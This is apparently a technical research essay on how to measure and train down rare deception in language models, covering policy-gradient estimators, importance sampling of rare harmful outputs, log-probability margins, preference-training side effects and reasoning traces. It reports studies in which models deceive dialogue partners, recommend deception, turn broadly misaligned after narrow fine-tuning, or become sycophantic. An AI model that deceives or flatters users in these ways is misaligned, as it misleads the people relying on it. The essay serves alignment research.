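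A gradient near zero correctly predicts that a tiny training step will barely change the lie rate, but it also means that training slows as lies disappear. In a model with one parameter, the log-odds of lying, plain gradient descent on D with a learning rate of 0.01 takes about 1,300 steps to reduce the lie rate from 50% to 10%, another 9,500 to reach 1%, and another 90,000 to reach 0.1%. Descent on log D takes about 310, 250 and 230 steps for the same three stages. These figures assume exact gradients. If the gradients were estimated from sampled replies, most steps in the last stage would have no lie to learn from.

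### What small groups do to the weighting

Davis and Recht derive a logarithm objective for rejection sampling and an arcsine objective for GRPO, both of which give extra weight to prompts with rare successes. However, these are limits for very large groups, and the formulas for finite groups are less encouraging.

Here a lie counts as the "success", so training steps go against the gradient. Each method multiplies a prompt's ∇D(x) by a factor. For the leave-one-out estimator, the factor is 1. Rejection sampling averages the scores of the lies in a group of k samples and skips groups that have none, and Davis and Recht's formula gives its factor as (1 − (1 − D)^k)/D. For GRPO, the factor is the average standard deviation of the labels in a group, divided by D(1 − D), which follows from a proof by Yang and colleagues.

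| Method | D = 50%, groups of 64 | D = 0.1%, groups of 8 | D = 0.1%, groups of 64 | D = 0.1%, unlimited groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 31.6 |
| Rejection sampling on lies | 2.0 | 8.0 | 62 | 1,000 |

With groups of eight, GRPO gives a prompt with a 0.1% lie rate hardly more weight than one with a 50% lie rate, because most groups sampled at the 0.1% rate contain no lie and so provide no gradient under any weighting. For rejection sampling, the factor is close to k for all lie rates D far below 1/k, so in that range the method again follows the plain rate, with a higher learning rate.

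With rejection sampling, the factor also depends on which label counts as a success. A developer using it to reduce deception would normally train only on the honest replies. If 99.9% of replies are honest, the factor is 1.001, and rare lies get no extra weight. GRPO's factor is the same whichever label it rewards.

All of this assumes 0/1 labels. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample for graded rewards, with three equally likely replies, rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and groups of two. The true gradient with respect to the three logits is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), while the normalised estimate is on average proportional to (−2, 0, 2), because dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The two directions are close, with a cosine of 0.98, but only the true gradient makes the middle reply less likely.

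### Training against common deception

Policy gradients are much easier to estimate when the model deceives often. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied conversations between two language models, one of which could gain by misleading the other. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. A judge flagged 36% of the seller's turns as deceptive on average, so 64 turns would contain about 23 deceptive ones.

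For training, Abdulhai and colleagues used a measure they call belief misalignment. A language model states what the buyer believes about the house before and after the conversation. The measure is how much further from the truth these beliefs have moved, per turn by the seller, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, slightly better than the four other measures they tried. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task with several methods:

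| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE against misalignment | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| PPO against misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The paper's headline figure is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.11 for the PPO model. Abdulhai and colleagues started training from a different model, and relative to that model the reduction is 74%. Both percentages are based on a graded measure of how far the buyer was misled, so a score of 0.11 does not mean that 11% of replies were lies. The measure can be negative before rescaling, so percentage changes also depend on where the rescaling puts zero.

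Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the PPO model's task reward is about a quarter lower than that of either Llama model. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues achieved more than half of PPO's reduction in deception with no loss of reward. The experiment is still good evidence that sampled gradients can reduce deception that a model shows in a large share of its turns, but it does not test whether they can lower a lie rate from 1% to 0.01%.

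### Sampling bad replies on purpose

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe for cases where unwanted replies are rare. It trains a second model, the proposal, to produce low-reward replies that the main model might plausibly give. Each training step samples replies from both models. RePULSe applies an ordinary REINFORCE update to the main model's replies to maintain the average reward. It also reweights the proposal's replies to correct for the proposal's sampling probabilities, and lowers their log-probability under the main model.

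If the reweighted replies followed the main model's own distribution over bad replies, their average score would be S_lie, the gradient of log D, with "bad" in place of "deceptive". The second update would then descend the logarithm of the bad-reply rate, which does not stall as the rate falls. In practice, Zhao and colleagues weight replies by exp(−βr), where r is the reward and β is a positive constant, so the update descends the logarithm of the average of exp(−βr). These weights let the proposal learn even when none of its samples is bad enough to cross a threshold. A version with a hard threshold did worse in limited tests.

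Their first experiment was small enough to check exactly. DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion was bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. With only two tokens, they could add up the probability of every bad completion, at a cost of about 50,000 evaluations of the model. REINFORCE and PPO lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended far below them, with almost the same average reward. (The reward was a toxicity classifier's rating, and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, typical completions ended up as "member member" or "contributor contributor".)

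Two larger experiments used a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. One used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with replies of up to 20 tokens, and the other used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with replies of up to 100. A reply was bad if a reward model rated it below a strict cut-off. For a given average reward, RePULSe produced bad replies less often than the alternatives, although in the smaller model the advantage appeared only at the low end. Every method had the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

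These experiments measured toxic or low-rated text, and the results may not carry over to deception, where a lie may read just like an honest answer. Zhao and colleagues also report that the advantage depends on training nearly to convergence. With weaker penalties for drift, baselines that trained for twice as many passes did much better than RePULSe. They expect the proposal to do poorly if the original model rarely produces bad output, because the proposal then has little to learn from. A developer trying to remove the last few lies from a mostly honest model would be in this situation.

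### Measuring a rare rate and getting its gradient

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also sample bad replies on purpose, but only to measure how often the original model would give them. They take an unsafe variant q of the model π and estimate the rate as the average of

(π(y|x) / q(y|x)) J(x, y)

over replies sampled from q. This is importance sampling. The ratio corrects for the fact that q produces bad replies too often, and the estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every bad reply that π can.

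To build q, they add a "steering vector" to the model's internal activations. They compute this vector from the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. They then bring q closer to the original model, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search picks the settings. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

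Most of these tests concerned harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests, but with 10,000 samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer, in one case raising it from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If lie rates are as sensitive to wording, a few phrasings could account for most of ∇D, and a test set could easily miss them. Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of hallucination and of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was rarer than hallucination, and importance sampling helped more in estimating its rate.

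The estimated rate alone does not give a gradient, but the same samples can. Multiplying each term by the reply's score under the original model gives

∇D(x) = E_q[ (π(y|x) / q(y|x)) J(x, y) s(x, y) ]

An ideal q would produce only lies, in the same proportions as the original model. The ratio would then equal D for every reply, and the relative error of the gradient along a given direction would be c/√n, regardless of the lie rate. In the earlier example with c = 3, a 10% error would take 900 replies instead of a million. A steered model will fall short of this ideal. Even a proposal that works well for estimating the rate may not work well for the gradient, which depends more on lies with large scores. If the steered model hardly ever tells a certain kind of lie, a sample of realistic size will leave that kind out of both estimates.

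Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss the same limitation for rare inputs. They study small models that always output their most likely token, and estimate how often a random input leads to a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They point out that gradient descent on a differentiable estimate of such a probability could reduce it. With importance sampling, however, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause the behaviour and trains on them, so any failures the search misses stay uncorrected.

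Their alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extrapolates to the rare event, without needing an example of it. This was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. So far, it works only for single tokens in models of up to four layers, a much simpler case than a judge's verdict on a whole reply.

Tracking the probability of one reply chosen in advance takes less compute than sampling replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in most of their experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information. They write out a specific harmful answer and compute the probability that the model gives it, which takes a single pass through the model and works however small the probability is. This probability is smooth in θ, and its gradient can be computed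 exactly. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one answer may not reflect how likely the model is to give a harmful answer of any kind.

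## Does raising the log-probability of a chosen lie raise the deception rate?

Raising the log-probability of a chosen lie often raises the deception rate. But a gradient step that does this can also make the model lie less overall, if other lies lose more probability than the chosen one gains. Researchers still rely on fixed replies because scoring them takes little compute, even when lies are rare.

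The method is teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the model a finished reply and reads off the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to log π(y|x), the log-probability of the whole reply. (If the model reasons before it answers, this number also depends on the reasoning text that comes first.)

### Four surrogates and what they leave out

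Most surrogates of this kind take one of four forms:

- the log-probability of a chosen lie ℓ, which is log π(ℓ|x)
- its per-token mean, which divides log π(ℓ|x) by the number of tokens in ℓ
- the log-probability margin, M = log π(ℓ|x) − log π(h|x), where h is a fixed honest reply to the same prompt
- the probability of a multiple-choice option such as "A" as the first token of the reply, often rescaled so that the listed options sum to 1

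All four leave out other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can score badly because the model gives a synonym more probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect as the total probability of all wordings of the listed answers, minus the probability of the listed wordings.

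The probabilities of one fixed lie ℓ and one fixed honest reply h only bound the deception rate D. On a single prompt x, D is at least π(ℓ|x) and at most 1 − π(h|x). If the prompt asks for a bare yes or no, and the false answer has probability 0.30 and the true one 0.45, D is between 0.30 and 0.55. If the two replies are 100 tokens each, with probabilities around e^−100, the bounds are effectively 0 and 1.

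Length directly affects the first and third surrogates because every extra token lowers a reply's log-probability. Dividing by length removes this effect but can reverse the result. Suppose a 10-token lie has a log-probability of −10 and a 40-token honest reply has −24. The lie's margin over the honest reply is +14 when summed over tokens, but −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4 per token. If training then adds 3 to the lie's log-probability and 4 to the honest reply's, the summed margin falls by 1 and the per-token margin rises by 0.2.

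Such reversals occur in real data. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often four preference-trained models assigned a higher probability to the reply people preferred than to the rejected one. On one dataset the figure was 40–42% with summed log-probabilities and 53–54% with per-token means. They add that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so the per-token mean does not correspond to how often the model would write a given reply.

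A fixed reply may also be one the model would almost never write. If training raises a lie's log-probability from −100 to −50, the surrogate changes greatly, but the model still has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of writing that lie.

### How the margin differs from the rate

The margin has an exact relation to the deception rate on a single prompt. The probability of the chosen lie is D multiplied by that lie's share of all deceptive replies. The probability of the honest reply is 1 − D multiplied by its share of all honest replies. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

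M = log-odds of D + log(share of ℓ among lies) − log(share of h among honest replies)

The margin therefore tracks the log-odds of deception perfectly as long as the two shares stay the same. Fine-tuning that only changes the model's style can change both shares a lot. If the new style resembles the chosen lie more than the chosen honest reply, the margin rises even if the model lies no more often.

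The gradient of the margin M is s(ℓ) − s(h), the difference between the scores of one deceptive reply and one honest reply. The gradient of the log-odds is S_lie − S_hon, which uses the average scores over all deceptive and all honest replies. If a researcher samples ℓ from the model's own lies and h from its own honest replies, the margin's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the log-odds gradient, based on one pair. If a person or another model wrote the replies, the estimate is generally biased, and adding more pairs from the same source reduces the noise but not the bias. Even pairs sampled from the model go out of date as training changes it.

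Averaging over prompts adds another difference. The average margin gives every prompt the same weight, as the average log-odds does, while the gradient of D weights each prompt by D(x)(1 − D(x)). Multiplying each prompt's margin gradient by that factor would correct this, but it requires an estimate of D(x), which usually comes from sampling replies, the step that the margin was meant to avoid.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures broad misalignment with an equally weighted margin of this kind, using bad and good replies of matched length. Where possible, it also reports the bad reply's log-probability separately, because the good reply's log-probability can change for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

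### A step towards a lie that lowers the rate

In this example, a prompt has six possible replies, whose logits are the model's only parameters, and the temperature is 1. The chosen lie, A, has probability 0.01. Lie B has 0.59, and the four truthful replies have 0.10 each, so the deception rate D is 0.60. The last column shows the probabilities after a gradient step of size 0.1 to raise the log-probability of lie A.

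| Reply | Probability | Gradient of log π(A) | Gradient of D | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie A | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Lie B | 0.590 | −0.59 | 0.236 | 0.577 |
| Each truth | 0.100 | −0.10 | −0.060 | 0.103 |

The gradients of lie A's log-probability and of the deception rate D have an inner product of 0.99 × 0.004 − 0.59 × 0.236 + 4 × 0.10 × 0.060, or about −0.11, and a cosine of −0.36. The step makes lie A about 15% more likely but lowers D from 0.600 to 0.589. D falls because the step lowers every other reply's logit in proportion to that reply's probability, so lie B's logit falls almost six times as far as each truth's.

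The reverse step is more worrying, since a developer might well train against a known lie. Lowering the log-probability of lie A with a step of the same size raises D to 0.611, as lie B becomes more likely and every other reply becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Pushing down a reply moves probability from unlikely replies to the most likely one, and the effect is stronger the less likely the pushed-down reply already was. Training against a lie that the model hardly ever tells can therefore make its most common lie more likely.

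Using a margin solves the problem in this small model. A step along the gradient of the margin between lie A and one of the truths raises lie A's logit, lowers that truth's logit and leaves lie B's unchanged, so D must rise. The gradients of the margin and of D still point in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.17.

In a neural network, replies share parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose lie B and one of the truths, T, open with the same words, and a single parameter w raises the logit of lie A and lowers the logits of B and T by the same amount. Raising w by 0.1 increases the margin of A over T by 0.2, but D falls from 0.600 to 0.583, a drop of 0.07 in the log-odds of deception. The margin still rises because A now makes up a larger share of the lies and T a smaller share of the truths.

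### When the signs agree

On a single prompt, a small step up the log-probability of ℓ raises D exactly when

⟨s(ℓ), S_lie⟩ > ⟨s(ℓ), S_hon⟩

For the deception rate to rise, the chosen lie's score must have a larger inner product with the average score of the model's lies than with that of its honest replies. Lie A in the table does not meet this condition, since its inner product is −0.19 with the average for lies and +0.28 with the average for honest replies.

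If the logits are independent and the temperature is 1, the condition becomes

π(ℓ) + (D / (1 − D)) × (sum of squared probabilities of honest replies) > sum of squared probabilities of lies

The model's most likely lie always satisfies this condition. In the example, the gradient of lie B's log-probability has a cosine of 0.999 with ∇D. In any network, if a lie is drawn at random from the model's own replies, the gradient of its log-probability has a positive dot product with ∇D on average, because the average of these gradients over the model's lies is ∇D / D. The dot product can be negative for an individual draw, as it is for lie A.

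Real networks also generalise from one reply to another, which helps the signs agree. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how training on one example changes the log-probability of another. The change is a product of three factors: the competition between outputs in the softmax, how similarly the two examples' logits depend on the parameters, and the gradient of the loss. With independent logits, only competition remains. If the gradients of the logits for lies A and B have equal length and a cosine of ρ, and all other logits stay independent, the inner product in the counterexample becomes −0.111 + 0.231ρ, so raising the log-probability of lie A raises D when ρ is above about 0.48.

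Making a chosen lie more likely could easily make other wordings of it more likely too, but it might not do the same for unrelated lies. Researchers can check by sampling lies from the model and testing whether a small update that raises the chosen lie's probability also raises theirs.

The requirement is different when the margin is used only to monitor other training, not as a training target. The shares of the two fixed replies must then stay roughly constant, or at least change by less than the log-odds of D. This is guaranteed if the prompt allows only one deceptive and one honest reply, because both shares are then 1.

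### Where the probability goes in preference training

Preference learning trains a model to change a margin, so many experiments have tested the effects. Its best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the log-probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. If the preferred reply is honest and the rejected one is a lie, DPO lowers M. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss controls only the difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss does not directly constrain the probability of either reply, or where any lost probability goes.

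Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive what one small DPO step does to each reply. With C a positive constant,

- change in log π(h) ≈ C (‖s(h)‖² − ⟨s(h), s(ℓ)⟩)
- change in log π(ℓ) ≈ C (⟨s(h), s(ℓ)⟩ − ‖s(ℓ)‖²)

If the honest reply's score has a squared length of 1, the lie's has a squared length of 4, and their inner product is 1.5, then the honest reply's log-probability falls by 0.5C and the lie's by 2.5C. The margin improves by 2C, but both replies become less likely, and the lost probability goes to replies that nobody is tracking. If the two squared lengths are swapped, the honest reply and the lie both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training models to summarise text. The rejected reply's gradient was often the longer one, which made both log-probabilities fall.

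In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked which tokens gain probability when the preferred answer loses it. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time to prefer one single-token answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Gemma-2B on the same pair lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44 and raised that of "yes" and "Yeah". In both models, training widened the margin between "No" and "Never" but shifted probability towards the opposite of the preferred answer.

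A large fall in the probability of the chosen answer can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were variants of the same word, such as those with a lowercase letter or a leading space. Anyone tracking only the exact token "Yes" would wrongly conclude that the model had almost stopped agreeing.

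Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Much of what the two vectors share cancels out, so this difference may match unrelated or opposite words better than "No". For longer replies, the same analysis predicts the most displacement when the model represents the two replies similarly. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several other groups also attribute displacement to similar pairs, although they measure similarity differently.

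In the larger experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two replies were most similar prevented the drop more effectively than adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies.

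Neither experiment measured deception, but the mechanism implies that training on honesty pairs is most likely to shift probability to unintended outputs when the lie and the honest reply differ by only one word. Those same pairs are useful for clean measurement because length and style cancel out.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained the small model Pythia 2.8B with DPO and tracked the fraction of fixed pairs of replies that it ranked correctly and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's generated replies to a baseline's. Both measures rose together while the parameters were close to their starting values. Later, the ranking kept improving but the generated replies got worse, even though the test loss was still falling.

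Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and three training methods. Larger margins did not reliably improve the replies, and with two of the methods, very large margins coincided with worse replies after about 1,000 steps. Both studies measured general quality, and both optimised the margin directly, which is the hardest test for any surrogate. A margin used only to monitor training on some other loss may remain reliable for longer.

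### Multiple-choice options

Scoring an option letter appears to avoid the problem of wording, since "A" has few synonyms, but the model may not start its reply with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option at the first token with the answer in the text the model then wrote. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and in as few as 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% to 51.4% across six models.

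Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey questions. This matters for deception tests such as MASK, where evasions are common and do not count as lies. A score that compares only the tokens "Yes" and "No" would count every evasion as one or the other. The prompt's format also had a strong effect. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, while the written answers were spread more evenly. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also tested Gemma-7b and found a mismatch of 56.8%. Typos and reordered options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers, except in the model whose first token already matched its text well.

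*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two reasons why a model's first token may not match its answer. The model may begin with something other than an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that is not its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The paper proposes prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply so that the option comes next.

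A retest on newer models shows that the readout can fail completely. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question to the model and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only five numbers as answers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers together had a median probability of about 10^−15, but rescaling them to sum to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUC, a measure of ranking, of 0.493, where 0.5 is chance. Starting the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.615.

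Guo and colleagues recommend recording the total probability of the permitted options next to every score, which requires no labels. A low total suggests that the score may be unreliable, but doesn't prove it. In another of their tests, the tokens "True" and "False" had a median combined probability below one in ten million, yet comparing them still predicted fairly well whether the model's trivia answers were correct, with a score of 0.860. Prefilling also forces an answer from a model that would have dodged the question, so the measured deception rate applies to the prefilled prompt and may differ from the rate on the original one.

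The clearest matched comparison comes from research on misgendering. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three datasets to test each item in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of pronouns in a fixed sentence and by letting the model write. The verdicts conflicted on 20.2% of items across six models. Despite agreement on the other 80%, the correlation between the two verdicts on one dataset was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun for which they could compute it. On that dataset, a model that failed an item under one method was hardly more likely to fail it under the other.

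Sampling the option instead of reading its probability removes the first-token problem, but the multiple-choice format may still affect the result. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had models answer each question 20 times and counted how often they picked the misaligned option. Removing suspect examples from a fine-tuning dataset lowered this rate, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour. But in open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning increased misalignment by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped.

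### Three misaligned models with nearly equal margins

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured both a margin and a sampled rate in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The rates below are for broadly misaligned replies, not lies. A reply counts if a judge finds it coherent and gives it an alignment score below 30. The margins are differences between per-token means.

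| Measurement | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in margin from fine-tuning, 10 validation prompts | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned replies, 168 other prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Margin, nine test prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned replies, same nine prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

In the first two rows, the finance model's rate is more than a quarter higher than the medical model's, but its margin shift is only 2% higher. This suggests that the margin misses a real difference, though the prompts differ and ten pairs are too few to settle much. The last two rows use the same nine prompts, and the finance model again comes first on both measures. The medical and sports models swap places, but their rates differ by only four replies out of 144, so the swap means little.

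The averages also don't show how much the two models differ on individual prompts. On one of the nine prompts, the sports model's margin was 0.31 higher than the medical model's, and on another it was 0.24 lower.

The source of the fixed replies may have narrowed the gaps between models. The medical model wrote all of them, good and bad, so they resemble its output more than that of the other two. This could raise the medical model's margin relative to theirs without any difference in behaviour. The size of the shift also suggests that changes in the shares matter a great deal. If both replies in a pair were 100 tokens long, a per-token shift of 0.29 would be a summed shift of 29, whereas a rise in the rate of misaligned replies from 0.1% to 27% changes the log-odds by only about 6.

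The margin tracked changes made within each model better. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, with those of the same heads in the original model. On the nine test prompts, replacing three heads that all the fine-tuned models had in common lowered the margin by 0.057 in the medical model, 0.120 in the finance model and 0.100 in the sports model. Replacing five heads chosen separately for each model lowered the rate of misaligned replies by 16.0, 38.2 and 30.6 percentage points. The order of the models is the same for both effects, and the effects are close to proportional, although the sets of heads differ and there are only three models.

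## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

When a model reasons before it answers, its deception rate is an average over all the reasoning traces it might write. Training can raise this rate without changing how the model answers after any particular trace, by making the traces that tend to lead to deceptive answers more common. A teacher-forced answer follows one fixed trace, or none, so its gradient misses this effect.

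### Two ways to change the rate

Let z be a reasoning trace, π(z) the probability that the model writes it for a given prompt, and q(z) the probability that the answer after it is deceptive. The expected deception rate on that prompt is

D = Σ_z π(z) q(z)

Both factors depend on the parameters θ. The product rule gives ∇D = Σ_z [q(z) ∇π(z) + π(z) ∇q(z)]. Replacing ∇π with π ∇log π, as in the score-function identity, turns the sum into an average over sampled traces:

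∇D = E[q(z) ∇log π(z) + ∇q(z)]

The trace term, q(z) ∇log π(z), accounts for changes in the probability of each trace, and the answer term, ∇q(z), accounts for changes in how the model answers after a given trace. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same mixed gradient for the probability of a correct answer.

When a surrogate teacher-forces the answer after one fixed trace z₀, its gradient is only ∇q(z₀). It omits the trace term and replaces the average answer term with its value for a single trace. Scoring the trace along with the answer would restore ∇log π(z₀), but only for one text chosen in advance, so the surrogate would have all the problems of a fixed reply.

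Suppose a model writes a trace that looks for an excuse to mislead with probability 0.3, and one that reviews the facts with probability 0.7. It lies 95% of the time after the first and 5% of the time after the second, so the deception rate D is 0.32. A training step lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.1 after either trace, but raises the log-odds of writing the excuse trace by 0.05. The answer term changes D by about −0.0047 and the trace term by about +0.0095, so D rises by about 0.005. But if a researcher uses teacher forcing to fix either trace, the measured deception rate falls.

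The trace term dominates here because the trace almost determines the answer. If the lie rates after the two traces were 55% and 45%, the same change in log-odds would affect D about twelve times as much through the answers as through the choice of trace, so holding the trace fixed would miss little of the total effect.

### Forced answers and reasoned answers

*Think Before You Lie* compares a model's answers with and without reasoning. It measures whether the model recommends deception, which may differ from whether the model itself deceives. In each dilemma, honesty has a drawback, such as losing a raise by giving a teammate credit for an analysis. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B in random order. In the forced condition, the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters immediately after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, the model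 first writes 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoning of any length, before they read the probabilities.

When they had to answer without reasoning first, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families favoured it more often after reasoning, and generally even more often when they reasoned for longer. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest after reasoning, but the length of its reasoning made almost no difference. Answers given without reasoning therefore overstate how often these models recommend deception when they are free to reason.

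This overstatement varies, so it could affect a gradient or a ranking of models, which a constant one would not. The researchers listed the scenarios in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer into an honest one and compared the lists between models. On average, two models shared only 17% of the scenarios that appeared on either list. Part of the shift came from the prompt, since asking a model to reason often made its forced answer honest before it had written any reasoning.

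Deceptive recommendations flip more often than honest ones on resampling, which the paper takes as evidence that deception is an unstable state. But the asymmetry follows from how common each answer is. If two traces are independent draws from the same model, "deceptive, then honest" is exactly as likely as "honest, then deceptive". Dividing by the frequency of the first answer gives

flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = (1 − D) / D

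where D is the average over all scenarios. A model that recommends honesty 80% of the time must have a deceptive flip rate four times its honest one, whatever its internal structure.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of traces that led to the same recommendation, blended the model's internal states at the end of each, and checked whether the probability of the recommended option stayed above one half. In Gemma 3 12B it did for all 192 honest pairs and for 83.9% of deceptive pairs. In Olmo 3 7B the figures were 100% and 49.7%. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B showed no difference unless the researchers added noise, so whether deceptive recommendations are less stable than honest ones seems to depend on the model.

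The flips mean that a surrogate based on one deceptive trace can give a poor estimate of the prompt's deception rate. Gemma 3 27B gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9 after reasoning, so q(z) was close to 0 or 1. A researcher who saves a deceptive trace and teacher-forces the answer will find that the lie has a probability near 1, even if most other traces for that prompt end honestly.

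Reading the traces does not fully solve this. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma's recommendation from traces cut off just before the decision. Gemini was right for about 97% of traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. It predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces, so on this balanced sample its predictions of deception were right roughly 95% of the time. The paper therefore understates Gemini's performance when it describes the 53% figure as chance. Still, Gemini judged nearly half of the deceptive traces to be honest, and a surrogate built from deceptive-looking traces would leave those out.

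### Reading the answer's probability instead of sampling it

When the answer is a single token, one pass of the model over the prompt and trace gives q(z) exactly. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the tokens that count as deceptive. With k sampled traces, the estimate of the gradient is

(1/k) Σ_i [(q_i − b_i) ∇log π(z_i) + ∇q_i]

where b_i is the leave-one-out baseline, with q in place of the labels. Zhou and colleagues use this form to train models on correct answers. Removing the baseline cost their 1.7-billion-parameter model more than three points of accuracy on a general-knowledge test. A forced answer could also supply the baseline, since it does not depend on the sampled trace. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called RLPR that subtracts a score computed without the trace, though it then clips the difference,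 which can bias the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues prove that replacing a sampled answer with the answer's exact probability never makes a single-sample estimate noisier. For any trace, the sampled estimate averages to the exact one, so sampling the answer can only add noise. Statisticians call this replacement Rao-Blackwellization. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its explicit use in training language models is only beginning.

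How much it helps depends on where the randomness lies. The variance of a 0/1 label splits into two parts:

D(1 − D) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Computing q exactly removes the last part. In the two-trace example, the total is 0.218 and differences between traces account for 0.170 of it, so computing q exactly removes only 22% of the variance in an estimate of D.

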